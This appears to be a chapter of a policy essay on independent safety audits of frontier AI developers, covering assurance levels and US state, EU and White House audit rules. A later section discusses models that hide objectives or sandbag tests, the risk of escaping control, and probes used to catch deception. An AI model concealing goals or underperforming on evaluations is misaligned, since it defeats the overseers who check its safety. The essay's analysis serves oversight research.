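Because audits differ in how much the auditor takes on trust, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. OpenAI's claim that it can halt any frontier research job within 35 seconds can illustrate them. At level 1, an auditor might watch a demonstration and read the company's test results, but could vouch for little beyond the system demonstrated. At level 2, the auditor might also read logs of real incidents and interview the staff who order halts. At level 3, the auditor would take even less on trust. At level 4, the auditor would have to rule out serious deception, such as a secret set of jobs that the halting system does not control.

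Level 1 is the best current practice, and the proposal recommends it as the minimum for all frontier AI. Level 2 is the near-term goal for the leading companies. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4, so even a good audit can't yet rule out that the company misled the auditor.

Higher levels of audit need more access. Depending on the level, auditors might examine a model's internal workings, the training process, management records and the allocation of computing power. Checking how computing power was allocated can reveal activity the company has left out. If a developer's computers could have done 100 units of work and its listed projects account for only 70, the auditor can ask about the remaining 30.

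Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information secret, since a thief could use it to copy a model or get round its safeguards. Under the proposal, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise material too sensitive to show to any outsider, though the auditor would have to trust the summary. The public would get a redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes regulators would get the full version.

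Brundage and colleagues also want each audit conclusion to lapse automatically when its assumptions stop being true. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing matters such as management, review major releases and incidents as they happened, and monitor fast-changing software continuously.

### Illinois from 2028

Illinois was the first US state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires audits of "large frontier developers", defined as companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

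From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks. That section requires a developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and involves a weapon of mass destruction, a crime or cyberattack by an unsupervised model, or a model that escapes control.

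The framework must cover ten subjects, including cybersecurity, outside assessments and the risks of internal use, but the Act doesn't specify how safe the developer must be. The audit therefore mainly establishes whether the developer meets its own specification. A developer could set a very high threshold for calling a model dangerous and still pass, much as MCAS largely met its specification. The auditor has some room to go further, because the report must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to make the framework work.

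Auditors are entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require auditors to read these materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials, like the public, are entitled only to a redacted version, which is less than Brundage and colleagues would sometimes give regulators.

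The Act sets no penalty for an unfavourable report and gives nobody the power to stop a model because of one. But the state's attorney general can sue a developer that skips the audit, makes misleading statements about its safety or breaks its own framework, and a report could supply the evidence. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $3 million is 0.6 per cent of annual revenue, so embarrassment may be a stronger deterrent than the fine. Penalising developers for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less in them.

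### California, New York and the European Union

Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and has the same $500 million threshold for its main duties. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and their reports on new models must describe the role of any outside evaluators, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. A California State Assembly analysis notes that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million.

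Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification, California will be able to enforce the law only in flagrant cases. The advocacy group adds that a company could lawfully announce that it does "essentially nothing" about the risks the law covers, or drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. The group preferred New York's RAISE Act, which at the time required reasonable safety protocols.

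New York has since repealed that version and replaced it with the one in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the new version uses the same language as California's law for the framework. Developers must describe how they use third parties to assess risk, but they choose those third parties themselves. Enforcement starts in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Large developers must also file a statement identifying themselves before they operate a frontier model in the state.

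The EU's AI Act covers human oversight and outside evaluation in separate provisions. Article 14 concerns oversight of high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid relying on them too much, and override or stop them. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, a legal requirement similar to Acme's two signatures. But for most uses on the Act's high-risk list, providers assess their own compliance.

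Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require outside evaluators for this, but developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice of July 2025 agree to appoint qualified independent ones. They are exempt if they search and can't find any, or if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the whole process.

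The European Commission has powers that no American state has taken. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which is 500 times the largest Illinois penalty for a single violation.

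### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. The first layer is a set of controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended. The second is an internal team that checks these controls, the third is an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and the fourth is an independent committee of the company's board that makes sure problems are fixed.

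The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may hire their auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to check. The companies will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by 31 January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

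All of this is voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce it. Duball also quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, regards the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. It commits the companies to outside checks that no US law yet requires, but the only certain consequence of ignoring it is damage to their reputations.

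| | Who is covered | What outsiders review | Who chooses them | What follows from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the Act and with the developer's own framework | The developer | Publication, and a possible lawsuit over any violation |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | The same, for the main duties | Whatever the developer asks them to | The developer | Disclosure in a summary, and a possible lawsuit if the developer broke its framework |
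| EU AI Act, Article 55, and code of practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious risks from the model | The developer under the code; the Commission can also send its own experts | The Commission can demand changes, restrict the model or impose a fine |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Whether internal controls work | The developer | The board committee is to ensure a remedy |

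An Illinois developer can satisfy parts of the state's law by complying with an equivalent federal rule, but only if that rule requires comparable independent audits. The accord is unlikely to qualify because it imposes no requirements.

### Whether tests of behaviour can support the claims

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that the available tests provide the wrong kind of evidence for the most important claims. Governments increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape control, but auditors mostly observe what a model does. As with the sandbagging that worried DeepMind's reviewers, a model that conceals an objective can behave in tests exactly like one without a hidden objective.

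Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence is of a kind that cannot support the claim, even though the claim may be true. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower matters, such as bias or whether a model has a particular ability. Their example from the AI Act is Article 14, which requires overseers to be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output. The Act does not define how accurate the interpretation must be, so a provider might comply by supplying a coloured map of which words influenced an answer, even if the map poorly reflects how the model reached it.

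They propose limiting the weight that laws give to behavioural tests and letting evaluators examine models internally. One method is a linear probe, a simple formula that researchers fit to a model's internal activity to separate, for example, honest answers from deceptive ones. In one study they cite, probes detected 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest ones. In another, teams with tools for examining a model's internals were much better at finding its hidden objective than a team without access to the data.

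These results are promising, but a probe would not prove that a model is honest. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. Among a million answers, the probe would catch at least 950 of the 1,000 deceptive ones but also flag 9,990 honest ones, so only about one flagged answer in eleven would be deceptive. An investigator could use the flags to decide where to look. Researchers also fit probes to known examples of deception, so a probe might miss a new kind that looks different inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu say these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap alone.

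The critique is right about hidden objectives, but its title overstates what the American laws demand. California requires a developer to explain how it manages catastrophic risk, and Illinois requires an auditor to check that the developer follows its framework. Neither state requires proof that a model has no hidden objectives, but the public may wrongly assume that an audit provides it.

Auditors can also find serious faults without determining a model's aims. Two outside researchers did so when they tested OpenAI's internal monitoring, for which they needed access to the company. Claims about isolation, logging and halting a job suit audits better than claims about a model's aims, and they matter whatever those aims are.

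### Auditors who depend on the company

In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will create meaningful oversight. The same doubt applies whenever a developer selects its own evaluator, because an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody asks for a favourable report.

The Illinois Act addresses the most obvious conflicts of interest. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, the fee may not depend on the result, and the auditor must disclose conflicts of interest. But the Act doesn't limit how many years the same auditor may serve, and it doesn't mention consulting work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises the case of a firm that helps design a developer's controls and then audits them. Accountants have faced similar conflicts.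 In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal the next year.

There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are hired affects what they report. Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely than those hired by the plants themselves to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit. The plants then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment contributed. Pollution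 measurements are also easier to recheck than assessments of an AI company's safety decisions.

Brundage and colleagues propose similar protections, including standard contracts that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and the industry. They also want research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on their clients. Defenders of the present rules can reply that companies pay for their own audits in finance too, and that an auditor with a reputation to protect will not risk it for one client. That argument is weaker for AI, because a handful of developers would provide most of the work and losing one of them could ruin a small audit firm.

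A government could assign auditors or do the audits itself, but it would then need expertise that it often lacks, as the FAA found. Trump has made a related argument against outside inspection, saying that the models are very complex and hard for anyone to come in and examine. The work at OpenAI is evidence against this, since the two researchers, given deep access, found important gaps in only three weeks.

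### Auditing without an agreed standard

Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no generally accepted standard exists for frontier AI safety. Existing standards can guide an auditor in sampling records and documenting conclusions. They don't establish how much testing a developer must do before calling a model safe to release.

The accord is even vaguer. Desai points out that it doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what makes one independent, so two developers could keep the same promise with very different audits. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent checks on auditors' work. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary on the accord, adds that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

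Both pieces come from people who make their living from audits. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. A rule that favoured accredited firms could bring it business while excluding non-profit evaluators that know more about frontier models. Her point about the accord is still correct, as its two-page text shows.

Waiting for a complete standard would also have drawbacks, because auditors learn what to look for partly by doing audits. A standard written too early might also reduce audits to ticking boxes. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that Congress created in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to supervise the auditors of public companies. The new body would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Under the accord, by contrast, the companies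 meet regularly to develop the standards themselves.

### Whether audits favour the largest developers

An audit takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large company's. A $5 million audit would take 1 per cent of the revenue of a developer earning $500 million, but 0.01 per cent for one earning $50 billion. Large companies can also hire the few people with the right expertise before smaller ones do, and can afford staff to answer auditors' questions. Desai warns that assurance too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market.

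Illinois largely avoids the problem by exempting developers with revenue below $500 million from the audit, and a company that grows past the threshold has at least 90 days before the duty begins. Audits could still reach smaller firms indirectly. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when buying AI, and insurers might require them too. If the largest developers have written the standards by then, smaller rivals will have to meet rules designed around the staff and budgets of larger companies.

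The exemption could leave dangerous models unaudited, because a company's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need more laws. A threshold based on what a model can do would follow the risk more closely, but somebody would have to test the model to find out whether the audit rule applied.
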